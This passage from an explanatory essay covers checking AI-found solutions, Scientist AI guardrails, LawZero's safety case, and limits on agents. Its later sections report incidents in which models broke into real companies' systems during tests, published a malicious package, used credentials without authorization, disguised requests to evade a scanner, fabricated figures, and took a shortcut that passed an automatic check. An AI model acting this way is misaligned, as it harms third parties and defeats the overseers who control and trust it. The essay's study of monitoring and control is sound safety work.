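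The wording of the original problem can matter as much as the code. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense, and presented the result as part of another Millennium Prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit objects that the official problem description excludes the weak form of existence OpenAI proved, unless the proof also establishes further properties. Running the code again can't settle this dispute, because it is about what the problem requires. A formal check can confirm that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but people still have to check whether that statement matches the original problem.

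### Proofs about software

The same issue affects proofs that a program is safe. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it many varied inputs. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

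РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, explains that Claude turned existing tests into mathematical statements and wrote proofs of them, which a separate program called Rocq checked. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library. A typical proof shows that a test program built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Claude sometimes had to fix a bug before it could prove this. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, so ordinary testing could easily miss it.

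The proofs apply only to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors that include all their library code in one file and run in a mathematical model of Linux. Most phones and laptops have other processors, whose machine code the proofs don't cover. A proof that a program won't crash also doesn't show that its output is correct, so an image library that turned every photograph into a black square could pass.

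In early 2026 an AI system rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved the new version correct for every possible input, as de Moura describes in *Lean* (2026). Any such proof requires a careful definition of "correct". For example, if the definition requires only that compressed files always decompress to the original, a program that leaves every file unchanged meets it, though it compresses nothing.

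The test with 21 known bugs suggests how much a good specification helps. Claude found eight of the bugs by writing informal proofs of correctness when it had to infer from the code what rule a program was supposed to follow, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. When Claude reviewed the code as an agent instead, having the rule raised the count from 11 to 20. In practice people may not know the rule until they have found the bug, so the higher counts are upper estimates of what a better specification would achieve.

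In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the bug test supports their point.

### Answer keys and experiments

Many problems have no formal statement to prove, so people compare a system's answer with an expert's. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with internet access and the ability to run code, got 49 right for under $3 each on average.

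Chandra and colleagues turned formulas into numbers so that a program could compare the answers. One question originally asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical type of particle, turn into light inside a material. They added specific values for the particle's mass and speed, which made the answer a number that was hard to guess. They later found that two of their questions left a convention unspecified, so that more than one number was correct, and they adjusted the answer key to allow for this.

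They also found that they had marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for unexpected solutions, since a system loses marks for a correct answer wherever the answer key is wrong.

The problem gets relatively worse as systems improve. Suppose 4% of the expert solutions are wrong, and a model is wrong on 2% of problems, independently of the experts. Ignoring the rare cases in which both are wrong, the chance that the model is right when they disagree is

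(0.04 × 0.98) / (0.04 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.96) ≈ 67%.

If the model were wrong half the time, the chance would be only 4%. People can usually trust the answer key over a weak model, but whenever a strong model disagrees with the key, they should reexamine both solutions.

A correct number can also come from an invalid derivation, as *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns. In its tests, giving models tools greatly reduced calculation errors but left conceptual errors at a similar level.

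A flawless derivation shows only what follows from a theory, so physicists need experiments to find out whether the theory describes the world. Experiments take longer and cost more than checking a proof, but they don't require anyone to understand the idea beforehand. They can also correct false claims of success, as Epoch AI's measurements did when models exaggerated how well their new training methods worked.

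### Trying it out

Someone considering an unexpected solution should check the problem statement first, because a wrong statement can make all the later checks useless. A good way to check it is to ask what the most useless or harmful solution that satisfies it would be. They can also give this question to a second AI system. The ambulance service's manager could satisfy "lower the mean response time" by declining distant calls, and anyone looking for a bad solution would probably find that one quickly.

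The next step is to check the result without relying on the system or its reasoning. If the system predicts that a second station would reduce the mean response time from 14 minutes to 7, the manager could take last year's calls and calculate how long each trip would have taken from the nearer of the two stations.

Then the manager should look for effects the specification doesn't cover. The second station might, for example, take experienced crews from the first or leave the service unable to replace its old vehicles. People close to the work are often the best ones to ask.

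Such effects can arise even when every answer is correct. In an October 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that further "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone was harming the long-term health of mathematics. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had solved entire research programs, leaving young researchers little time to adapt. Lean can't check whether these concerns are justified, and finding out may take years.

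When earlier checks leave doubts, a reversible trial is usually better than a full commitment. Instead of building a station, the manager could keep two ambulances at a fire station across the county for three months, and move them back if the plan failed.

A short trial would show the second station's effect on response times but little about its effect on deaths. Suppose 100 people a year currently die before help arrives and the station would save 14 of them. Over three months, that is 3.5 fewer deaths out of about 25, but the number of deaths would vary by about five from chance alone. If deaths occur independently, the expected difference between T years before the change and T years after it is 14T, with a standard deviation of √(100T + 86T). For the difference to be twice its standard deviation, T must be nearly four. The manager should therefore also watch measures that would change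 sooner, such as how many calls get no ambulance.

Small trials can also miss harms that depend on scale. A hundred air conditioners with a bad refrigerant would have done the ozone layer no measurable harm. The damage came from millions of machines and other products, and by then replacing them was slow and expensive. It is therefore safer to expand a successful trial in stages, and to keep measuring things that were never part of the original problem. This doesn't work if the first trial can't be undone, as when somebody releases a living organism that can spread. People need much stronger evidence before they start a trial like that.

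## Widening the system's model of the world without letting it act

When people can't undo a trial, they have to predict its effects beforehand. Suppose an AI agent manages a town's reservoir and proposes clearing the algae with a new chemical. Whether this is safe may depend on the reservoir's chemistry, the treatment plant, and what residents do if their water tastes odd. A system that modeled all of these could warn the town without controlling any valves.

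### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI as a safer alternative to agents. Its world model generates theories about cause and effect, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is correct.

A theory gains weight if it fits the data and loses weight if it takes a lot of information to state. If L is its length in bits, then

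P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) · 2⁻ᴸ,

so ten extra bits cut a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024 unless they make it fit the data better. The inference machine averages the predictions of all the theories:

P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, theory) · P(theory | data).

Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network approximates this sum. The world model can generate much of the network's training data by simulating what would happen if a theory were true. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the game of Go, whose rules fit on one page of code. Playing well takes a large network, but the rules can generate as many practice games as the network needs.

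Scientist AI would also learn from text differently than a language model, which learns what people tend to write. Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote X" as the observation and the truth of X as one possible cause of it. Another is that the writer was lying. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues consider an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. The system would learn more about the people making the claim without necessarily coming to believe it.

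Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three ingredients: intelligence, goals and the means to act. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, whereas a classifier trained only to match its data does not. They argue that an AI system needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one would prevent most such cases. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but limits both goals and the means to act, in case one limit fails. Its training is meant to avoid giving it goals. It can only report probabilities, and it keeps no memory between questions.

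Reported probabilities can still influence people. An operator could reduce this influence by asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, as with a counterfactual oracle.

### Using predictions to block actions

Scientist AI could work as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out. The guardrail estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

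Suppose the guardrail's world model contains three theories about the reservoir chemical, with these invented figures:

| Theory | Weight | Chance that someone becomes seriously ill |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight breaks the chemical down within hours | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| The chemical lingers and irritates some people's stomachs | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| The chemical reacts with chlorine at the treatment plant to form a poison | 0.05 | 0.6 |

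The average chance of serious illness is

0.70 · 0.001 + 0.25 · 0.02 + 0.05 · 0.6 = 0.0357,

or about 3.6%. The third theory accounts for 84% of this risk, although it is probably wrong.

A broader model of the world can make a system safer as well as more inventive. A model that covered lakes but not treatment plants would lack the third theory. The weights of the other two would rise to about 0.74 and 0.26, and the estimated risk would be 0.6%. If the town's limit were 1%, a system using this narrow model would approve the chemical, while one using the broad model would block it. A broad model might also trace the algae to fertilizer from farms upstream, which suggests a solution that needs no chemical.

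Adding theories can also lower the risk estimate, so a missing theory can make a guardrail too strict as well as too lax. For example, a model without the first theory would put the risk at about 11.7%, and with a limit of 5% it would block a chemical that the full model would allow.

The theories can also suggest a test. The town could mix some of the chemical with chlorinated water in a laboratory. Suppose the test would detect the poison 95% of the time if the third theory were true, and would never give a false alarm. If the test found no poison, the third theory's weight would drop to about 0.3% and the estimated risk to about 0.8%, which is below the 1% limit.

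Instead of averaging, a guardrail could use the worst theory whose weight is above some cut-off. The table shows how much the choice of rule matters:

| Rule | Risk with all three theories | Risk without the third theory |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the theory with the most weight | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average all the theories | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Use the worst theory with a weight of at least 1% | 60% | 2% |

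Bengio and colleagues reject the first rule because it commits the system to a single explanation when others are also plausible. They mainly describe averaging, but they also suggest blocking an action if it would be harmful under any sufficiently plausible reading of the safety instructions. For example, "Keep the residents safe" might or might not rule out a week of foul-tasting water.

The worst-theory rule depends heavily on the cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 5% to 6% would reduce the reported risk from 60% to 2%. The rule also depends on how the system counts theories. If the model split the poison theory into two versions with a weight of 2.5% each, both would fall below a 3% cut-off, while the average would stay the same.

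However, the worst-theory rule is less sensitive to errors in the weights. If the poison theory had a weight of 1% instead of 5%, the average would fall from 3.6% to 1.2%, but the worst-theory rule with a 1% cut-off would still give 60%. This makes the rule attractive when a mistake would be irreversible and waiting does little harm. If waiting is also dangerous, for example because the algae is poisonous, the rule is a poor choice and the town needs to compare the risks of both options.

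### How much of the world the model must cover

Some researchers want a proof of safety instead of an estimate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a framework with three parts: a world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification according to that world model. A proof about the reservoir could be flawless and still miss the poison if its world model left out the treatment plant.

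*AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) argues that a guardrail's world model must cover human society as well as the physical objects and forces the term often refers to, because AI actions also have social consequences. The reservoir chemical might be harmless but turn the water blue, which could lead residents to drink from untested wells. A model that covered only chemistry would not predict the switch to wells.

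Theories of society are much weaker than theories of physics. Worden points out that physicists know fairly precisely where Newton's laws apply, and that a few assumptions explain a great deal of data. Theories in history, psychology and economics have less clear limits and often can't predict what people will do. Scientist AI could represent this uncertainty by giving weight to many theories and a wide range of outcomes, which Worden expects would make a guardrail more cautious.

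That caution could make the guardrail useless. If uncertainty about society added a 5% chance of harm to every estimate, a guardrail with a 1% limit would block every action. Comparing the risk of acting with the risk of not acting would work better, since any danger present in both cases would cancel out.

A system with fewer possible actions needs a smaller world model. Worden gives the example of a steam locomotive, whose safety case can leave out streets, fields and beaches because the locomotive almost never leaves the rails. A guardrail for a robot arm in a locked cage might need to model little more than physics, as long as the arm can't affect anything outside the cage, but a guardrail for a chatbot that gives marriage advice needs a detailed model of people.

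Worden also argues that the world model should be conventional software, because nobody can give a manageable theory of how a large neural network produces its answers. For example, if a multiplication program consists of an enormous table of unknown origin, passing 120 tests doesn't guarantee that it will pass the next one.

Testing is somewhat more useful than this argument implies. If a program passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests, we can be about 95% confident that it fails on less than 0.1% of similar cases. But an agent looking for a plan that the guardrail will approve doesn't choose its cases at random, so it may find the rare failures. The argument is therefore stronger for guardrails than for programs that nobody is trying to get around. Conventional software has its own weakness, because a model written by hand leaves out whatever its authors didn't think to include, as MYCIN's treatment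 of cholera shows.

### LawZero's safety case

Bengio is the scientific director of LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is developing Scientist AI. In the summer of 2026, LawZero published a formal argument that training is unlikely to give the system hidden goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the predictor, the part of the system that estimates probabilities.

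Their main requirement is consequence invariance, which means training must never favor a predictor because of what its answers would cause. Otherwise it could learn to make its own forecasts come true, like the oracle that bankrupts a company by predicting its failure. To prevent this, developers would train the predictor on a fixed set of data. They also couldn't choose between two trained versions by checking which one's predictions came true after release.

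The formal definition uses symmetry. If two futures differ only in ways that the system's starting assumptions treat as equally likely, training must treat them alike. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the prediction itself affects which way it goes. Steering toward 5 would mean pushing up at both 3 and −3. A predictor that fully respects the symmetry can't do this, because any push up at 3 requires an equal push down at −3. But it could still steer toward zero, which the symmetry leaves unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They require only the training process to respect the symmetry, not the predictor itself, since a partly trained predictor will almost certainly violate it.

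A guardrail then decides whether to release each prediction. It compares the probability of a named harm H if the system releases the prediction with the probability if it doesn't. With logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)), it withholds the prediction when

logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold) ≥ α.

This limits the factor by which a prediction may raise the odds of harm. The same rule can apply to actions. Suppose the chance of serious illness in the town is 0.1% without the chemical. The full model's estimate of 3.6% multiplies the odds by about 37, and the narrower model's estimate of 0.6% multiplies them by about 6. A tenfold limit would therefore block the chemical under the full model's estimate but not under the narrower model's.

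The rule can give odd results if operators use the same limit everywhere. Raising a risk from 20% to 50% only quadruples the odds, so a tenfold limit would allow it. Operators therefore need a stricter limit wherever the background risk is already high. The same tenfold limit would block an increase from one in a billion to one in ten million, because that multiplies the odds by 100. The safety case sets a minimum value for the probabilities in this formula, which can solve this problem.

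The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of H too much even with the guardrail in place. It sorts predictors into bands according to their training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the most that training can multiply the share in any band. At every step of training,

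P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C · R.

The proof is that the share of dangerous predictors within each band is at most C · R, so the average over all the bands is too. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The theorem doesn't show that C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute them directly in practice. They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, harm occurs only if a mental health chatbot's guardrail misjudges 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If the mistakes were independent and each had a probability of 1 in 100, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

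They present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the assumption greatly affects the figure, because a single false belief, such as the belief that growing dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in 100 had that belief, R could be as high as 1%. Bengio and colleagues reply that a harmful pattern of errors would generally conflict with the predictor's other answers, and that training would penalize the conflict. They concede that this argument weakens if the relevant errors barely affect the training score.

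They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful consequences. Training could still favor dangerous predictors by accident, if they shared a feature that it rewards. Researchers could check by training many predictors and testing them for danger. Finding many dangerous ones would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

The safety case also depends on the breadth of the data. It defines danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, which may differ from what would happen. If nothing in the data suggested that the chemical might react with chlorine, a predictor that approved it would not count as dangerous. The theorem addresses hidden goals in the predictor, so it doesn't protect against mistakes caused by gaps in the data.

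It also excludes deliberate misuse, attacks on the training data, interactions between several predictors, and agents that people build around a predictor. Operators would also need a separate limit on total risk, because small risks can add up. If each of 100 answers multiplied the odds of harm by 1.1 and the effects compounded, the odds would rise by a factor of nearly 14,000.

Finally, people have to define H. A guardrail designed only to prevent human illness would not block a chemical that kills every fish in the reservoir but makes no one ill. Bengio and colleagues note that a definition of harm robust enough to withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that H can be imperfect here because the predictor isn't trained to optimize it. That is reasonable for the predictor, but an agent searching for plans that pass the guardrail could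 still find harmful ones that the definition misses.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the safety case, says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Safety still reduces usefulness, because the guardrail withholds answers. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but the system withholds this figure because it estimates a 30% chance that releasing it would lead to harm. A safety officer trying to avoid making the toxin by accident might get no answer either.

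### Can a system that only predicts be useful and safe?

Scientist AI still has to be asked a question. If the ambulance manager asks how likely route C is to be the fastest, the correct answer is a probability, and the idea of a second station doesn't come up. In the version that Fornasiere and colleagues describe, the system can also generate explanations. A generator proposes hypotheses freely and a neutral estimator judges them, so the generator doesn't have to be trustworthy. If the manager asked why people die before help arrives, the generator might propose that the ambulances all start too far from some of the callers. Adding a generator makes a good surprise more likely, but the manager still has to ask a wide enough question.

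Scientist AI could also propose experiments, such as mixing the chemical with chlorinated water, choosing those most likely to distinguish between its theories. People would decide whether to run them. Bengio and colleagues argue that scientific research therefore doesn't require an agent, although waiting for people to decide would slow the research.

A more serious objection is that people could turn the predictor into an agent. A program could query the predictor about what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, add the result to the next query, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a second copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous requests. They add that technical measures aren't enough without laws and treaties. Anyone who controls the whole system could remove the guardrail, and the commercial pressure to turn tools into agents would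 apply here too. LawZero is itself working on agentic extensions, which its safety case does not cover.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version could refuse questions about how agents would behave, such as how an expert chemist would make an illegal drug. Taken literally, this restriction would also block questions about how residents will react to blue water. A guardrail needs to answer such questions, so the restriction could apply only to the public version.

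Broad knowledge includes knowledge of people, which some researchers would rather keep out of AI systems because it makes manipulation easier. One reply is that Scientist AI would have no reason to manipulate anyone, since its training never rewards it for influencing people. A guardrail also can't detect manipulative messages without a model of how people respond to them. But the same knowledge would help a user write propaganda, a misuse that Bengio and colleagues mention, even if the predictor has no goals of its own.

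The last objection is that calculating the exact probabilities is intractable, so any real system has to approximate them. Bengio and colleagues reply that more computing power should bring the estimates closer to the correct values, and that a guardrail can use a stricter limit when its estimates are uncertain. The 2026 safety case adds the caution that errors might not fall steadily as computing power increases.

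A stricter limit helps when the system has the right theories but slightly wrong probabilities, though it may not help when an important theory is missing. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to a person with poor eyesight trying to find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. The person can learn where mountains tend to be, but can't be sure of having found them all. In the reservoir example, a system that never considered the poison theory could report a risk of 0.6% with great confidence. Giving the system every theory scientists have proposed would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't help with dangers nobody has thought of, such as the damage refrigerants could do to the ozone layer, which was unknown in 1930.

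### What exists so far

Scientist AI is still mostly a design. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported that neural networks could generate causal theories and sample them in roughly the right proportions. But researchers had tried this only in specific fields, with theories short enough for networks much smaller than leading AI models to generate.

The 2026 safety case contains definitions and proofs but no experiments, and it gives no measured values for C or R. It specifies what converting ordinary text into attributed claims must achieve but doesn't give a complete algorithm for doing it. The design requires training a predictor from scratch, so the full argument doesn't cover a system adapted from an existing language model. Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is testing the components at increasing scales, but they give no results. As of July 2026, LawZero had not published measurements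 showing that a complete Scientist AI was accurate or safe.

Bengio and colleagues propose a simpler version that would be easier to build, which involves fine-tuning an existing language model to write short explanations of what an action might do and estimate the risk. This could catch the chlorine reaction if the model considered it, but the model would still have learned by imitating people, which the full design is meant to avoid.

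Bengio and colleagues suggest several tests that don't require a finished system. Researchers could check whether a predictor gives the same probability when they rephrase or translate a statement, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X". They could also fine-tune a language model with the new training method and compare it with ordinary models. An especially useful test for a guardrail would be to hide a known danger, such as the chlorine reaction, among routine proposals and measure how often the system identifies it without a hint.

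## Letting the system act: setting and testing limits

A guardrail that identifies the chlorine reaction doesn't remove the algae from the town's reservoir. If the town lets an AI agent deal with the algae, the agent can take water samples, treat one small inlet, watch what happens and revise its plan. People often discover unexpected solutions through such experiments, which a system that only answers questions can't run.

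But an agent can also carry out a bad idea before anyone hears of it. An ambulance service's agent with access to the dispatch software could start declining distant calls, even though that is outside its scope.

### Four break-ins during tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. These exercises prescribe no method, as Anthropic noted in its first account in July. The prompts didn't list which systems were in scope, and they said the models had no internet access when a configuration error had in fact left it open.

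Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet early and spent most of its run trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository that supplies most Python software. It eventually succeeded, and 15 outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages. The model used login details from one of these systems to enter a company's live database.

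In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 generally called its surroundings a simulation and treated the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise. Anthropic later showed each piece of output from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly judged only about 1% that way during the run.

An internal research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had found was real, and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It then broke into a neighboring system, which it took for another contestant's target. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. This may have been luck, because it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of the reruns from that point.

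Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, but it assumed that a system it could reach from the exercise must be part of the exercise. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and also broke into a third party's machine during the same run.

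In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to think the real systems were part of the exercise. It later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. The September assessment describes two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

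### A closed task in an open world

The exercises were designed on the assumption of a closed world, in which everything the model could reach had been put there for it to attack. The configuration error made that assumption false. The models had evidence of this, and using it better would have helped. When Anthropic inserted a statement into the research model's reasoning that its surroundings were real, the model backed off in every rerun. A clear message that its connection led to the public internet also stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the package by its original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

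Weaker evidence affected Mythos 5's statements much more than its actions. When signs of a real system appeared just before it committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, roughly the same as without those signs.

Opus 4.7's behavior depended mainly on what it was told about permission. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified reruns, and in 67% when it also saw a record showing that the business was years old. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Along with a broad model of the world, an agent therefore needs to consider whose systems it is using and who has agreed to that use.

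An agent also needs a sensible rule for acting under doubt. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 at one point in a replay, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%, or less. Suppose that breaking into a real company is 100 times as bad as solving the exercise is good, and let p be the probability that the company is real. Continuing makes sense only if

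(1 − p) · 1 > p · 100,

which requires p to be below 1/101, or about 1%. By this standard, even a doubt of 2% was a reason to stop. Mythos 5 replied that its next step was only to register an account, but a series of minor steps can still lead to serious harm.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but that remedy isn't available when the work requires the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model also took a series of unauthorized actions in that test.

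### Agents that keep going

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a similar incident in July, when several OpenAI models escaped their isolation during cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Other cases arose from more ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that OpenAI designed to work alone for long periods and that disproved Erdős's geometry conjecture. When earlier models met a restriction, they usually stopped and returned to the user, but this one often looked for a way around it.

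In one test, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it invented a technique that gave a significant improvement. It was told to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the task came from a public contest that took submissions on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and then posted the results on GitHub. It had found relevant information outside its instructions, but it put that information ahead of a limit its user had set.

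OpenAI published six more reports in September. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), one user asked for the names of all lakes above a certain size. The model found the right answer by running code, but the instructions told it to cite a web page. It uploaded its file to the internet without asking so that it could cite the file. In another case, a model looking for a county's earnings figures used somebody's access key without authorization. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up.

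Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports further incidents in October involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI classed two as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and did something deceptive. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased its records, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests and otherwise relied mostly on what companies had published. The list therefore can't show how often agents exceed their tasks, and it may omit worse cases that nobody caught or reported.

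### Measuring how often agents overstep

To measure how often models overstep their limits, Anthropic built two simulated tests in which a model could finish a task only by doing so. One was a security exercise whose solution lay outside the stated scope. The other covered software engineering, data and machine learning, and running computer systems, with tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox (a restricted computing environment). The table gives the share of runs in which selected models overstepped.

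| Model | Severely harmful act in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The models rank differently on the two tests. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but caused severe harm in a third of the security runs, so a good result in one setting is limited evidence about another. Anthropic also advises caution about the absolute rates in the security exercise. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, and the output of the models that caused severe harm included statements that some or all of their surroundings were fake, which was true.

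These rates apply only to tasks with no legitimate solution. To estimate how often an agent will overstep in ordinary use, a company also needs to know how many of its tasks are impossible. Suppose it gives agents 10,000 coding tasks a week and one in 200, or 50 in total, is impossible as stated. At Opus 5's rate of 15%, the company should expect seven or eight attempts to leave the sandbox each week. Better task descriptions would reduce this number even if the model stayed the same.

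Anthropic did not foresee the incidents from its pre-release tests, because none of the tests combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no solution in scope. It has since added such a test, and OpenAI has also built new evaluations from failures it observed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a company that keeps patching the latest problem is sitting on a time bomb. His warning is fair for failures nobody has seen yet, but it isn't a reason to leave known ones untested. OpenAI says that no fixed set of tests can reveal every behavior in advance, and recommends limited, monitored use before wider release.

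### Permissions and allowed targets

The most direct limit is a list of the systems an agent may use and what it may do in each. Anything not on the list is forbidden, which applies the closed-world assumption to permission. Opus 4.7 came close to assuming the opposite, that whatever it could reach was allowed.

Writing the list into the prompt gives only weak protection. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped.

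Technical permissions don't depend on the agent's memory. If an agent has no password for the payroll system, it can't change anyone's salary, even if it forgets an instruction not to. But these permissions work only if somebody sets them up correctly, and a persistent agent has many hours to find a mistake.

Operators can add an automatic check on each action. One such check, in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions, perhaps because they looked like a normal security exercise, which the check had instructions to allow.

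Strict permissions also block useful initiative. A coding agent that may edit only the billing page can't repair a fault in shared code that makes the bills wrong. An ambulance agent that may change only routes can't station two ambulances across the county. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent read widely but change very little, so that it can find the shared fault and report it. But wide read access may expose private records that the agent doesn't need.

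### Stopping to ask

Someone who gives an agent a task should also give it an acceptable way to fail. Anthropic reran the research model's exercise, this time telling the model that if a fault in the environment made the task impossible, it could end the task without penalty by giving a valid reason. In every rerun, the model quit within four steps of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit without being told it could, and a working exit command might have prevented its break-in.

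Developers can also train models to stop at legitimate obstacles. Anthropic has training tasks that contain such an obstacle and reward the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with some early tasks of this kind and another without them. The second version's training also penalized unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made models lazy. It now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment, and it no longer thinks the tasks were particularly responsible for the laziness.

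Many products ask the user to approve each sensitive action, but OpenAI found that this can miss the combined effect of several actions. In one case, its long-running model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. An automatic scanner blocked the first attempt, and the model disguised the next one to evade the scanner. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that checks the whole run and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

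A monitor can also be misled by an agent's mistaken account of events. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could read the reasoning, which kept describing the surroundings as simulated. With the research model, the monitor did better when it could read the reasoning, because it detected the harm only when the reasoning mentioned it. It may be worth running the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

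However, most pauses may be unnecessary. Suppose one action in 1,000 is out of bounds, and a monitor catches 95% of those but also stops 2% of harmless actions. In 1,000 actions, it will stop about 20 harmless ones and one that is out of bounds. The user loses time on each false alarm and may start approving everything. OpenAI made its first monitor deliberately cautious and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

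### Between the goal and the action

Approval also depends on whether the person can tell what the agent is doing. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, describe a goal-plan-execution gap. A user supplies a goal, and the agent turns it into a plan and carries it out with whatever tools it has. Either step can go wrong. The user has also delegated discretion over how to do the work.

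Their main evidence comes from a biology laboratory that was testing coding agents. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the final numbers passed the automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

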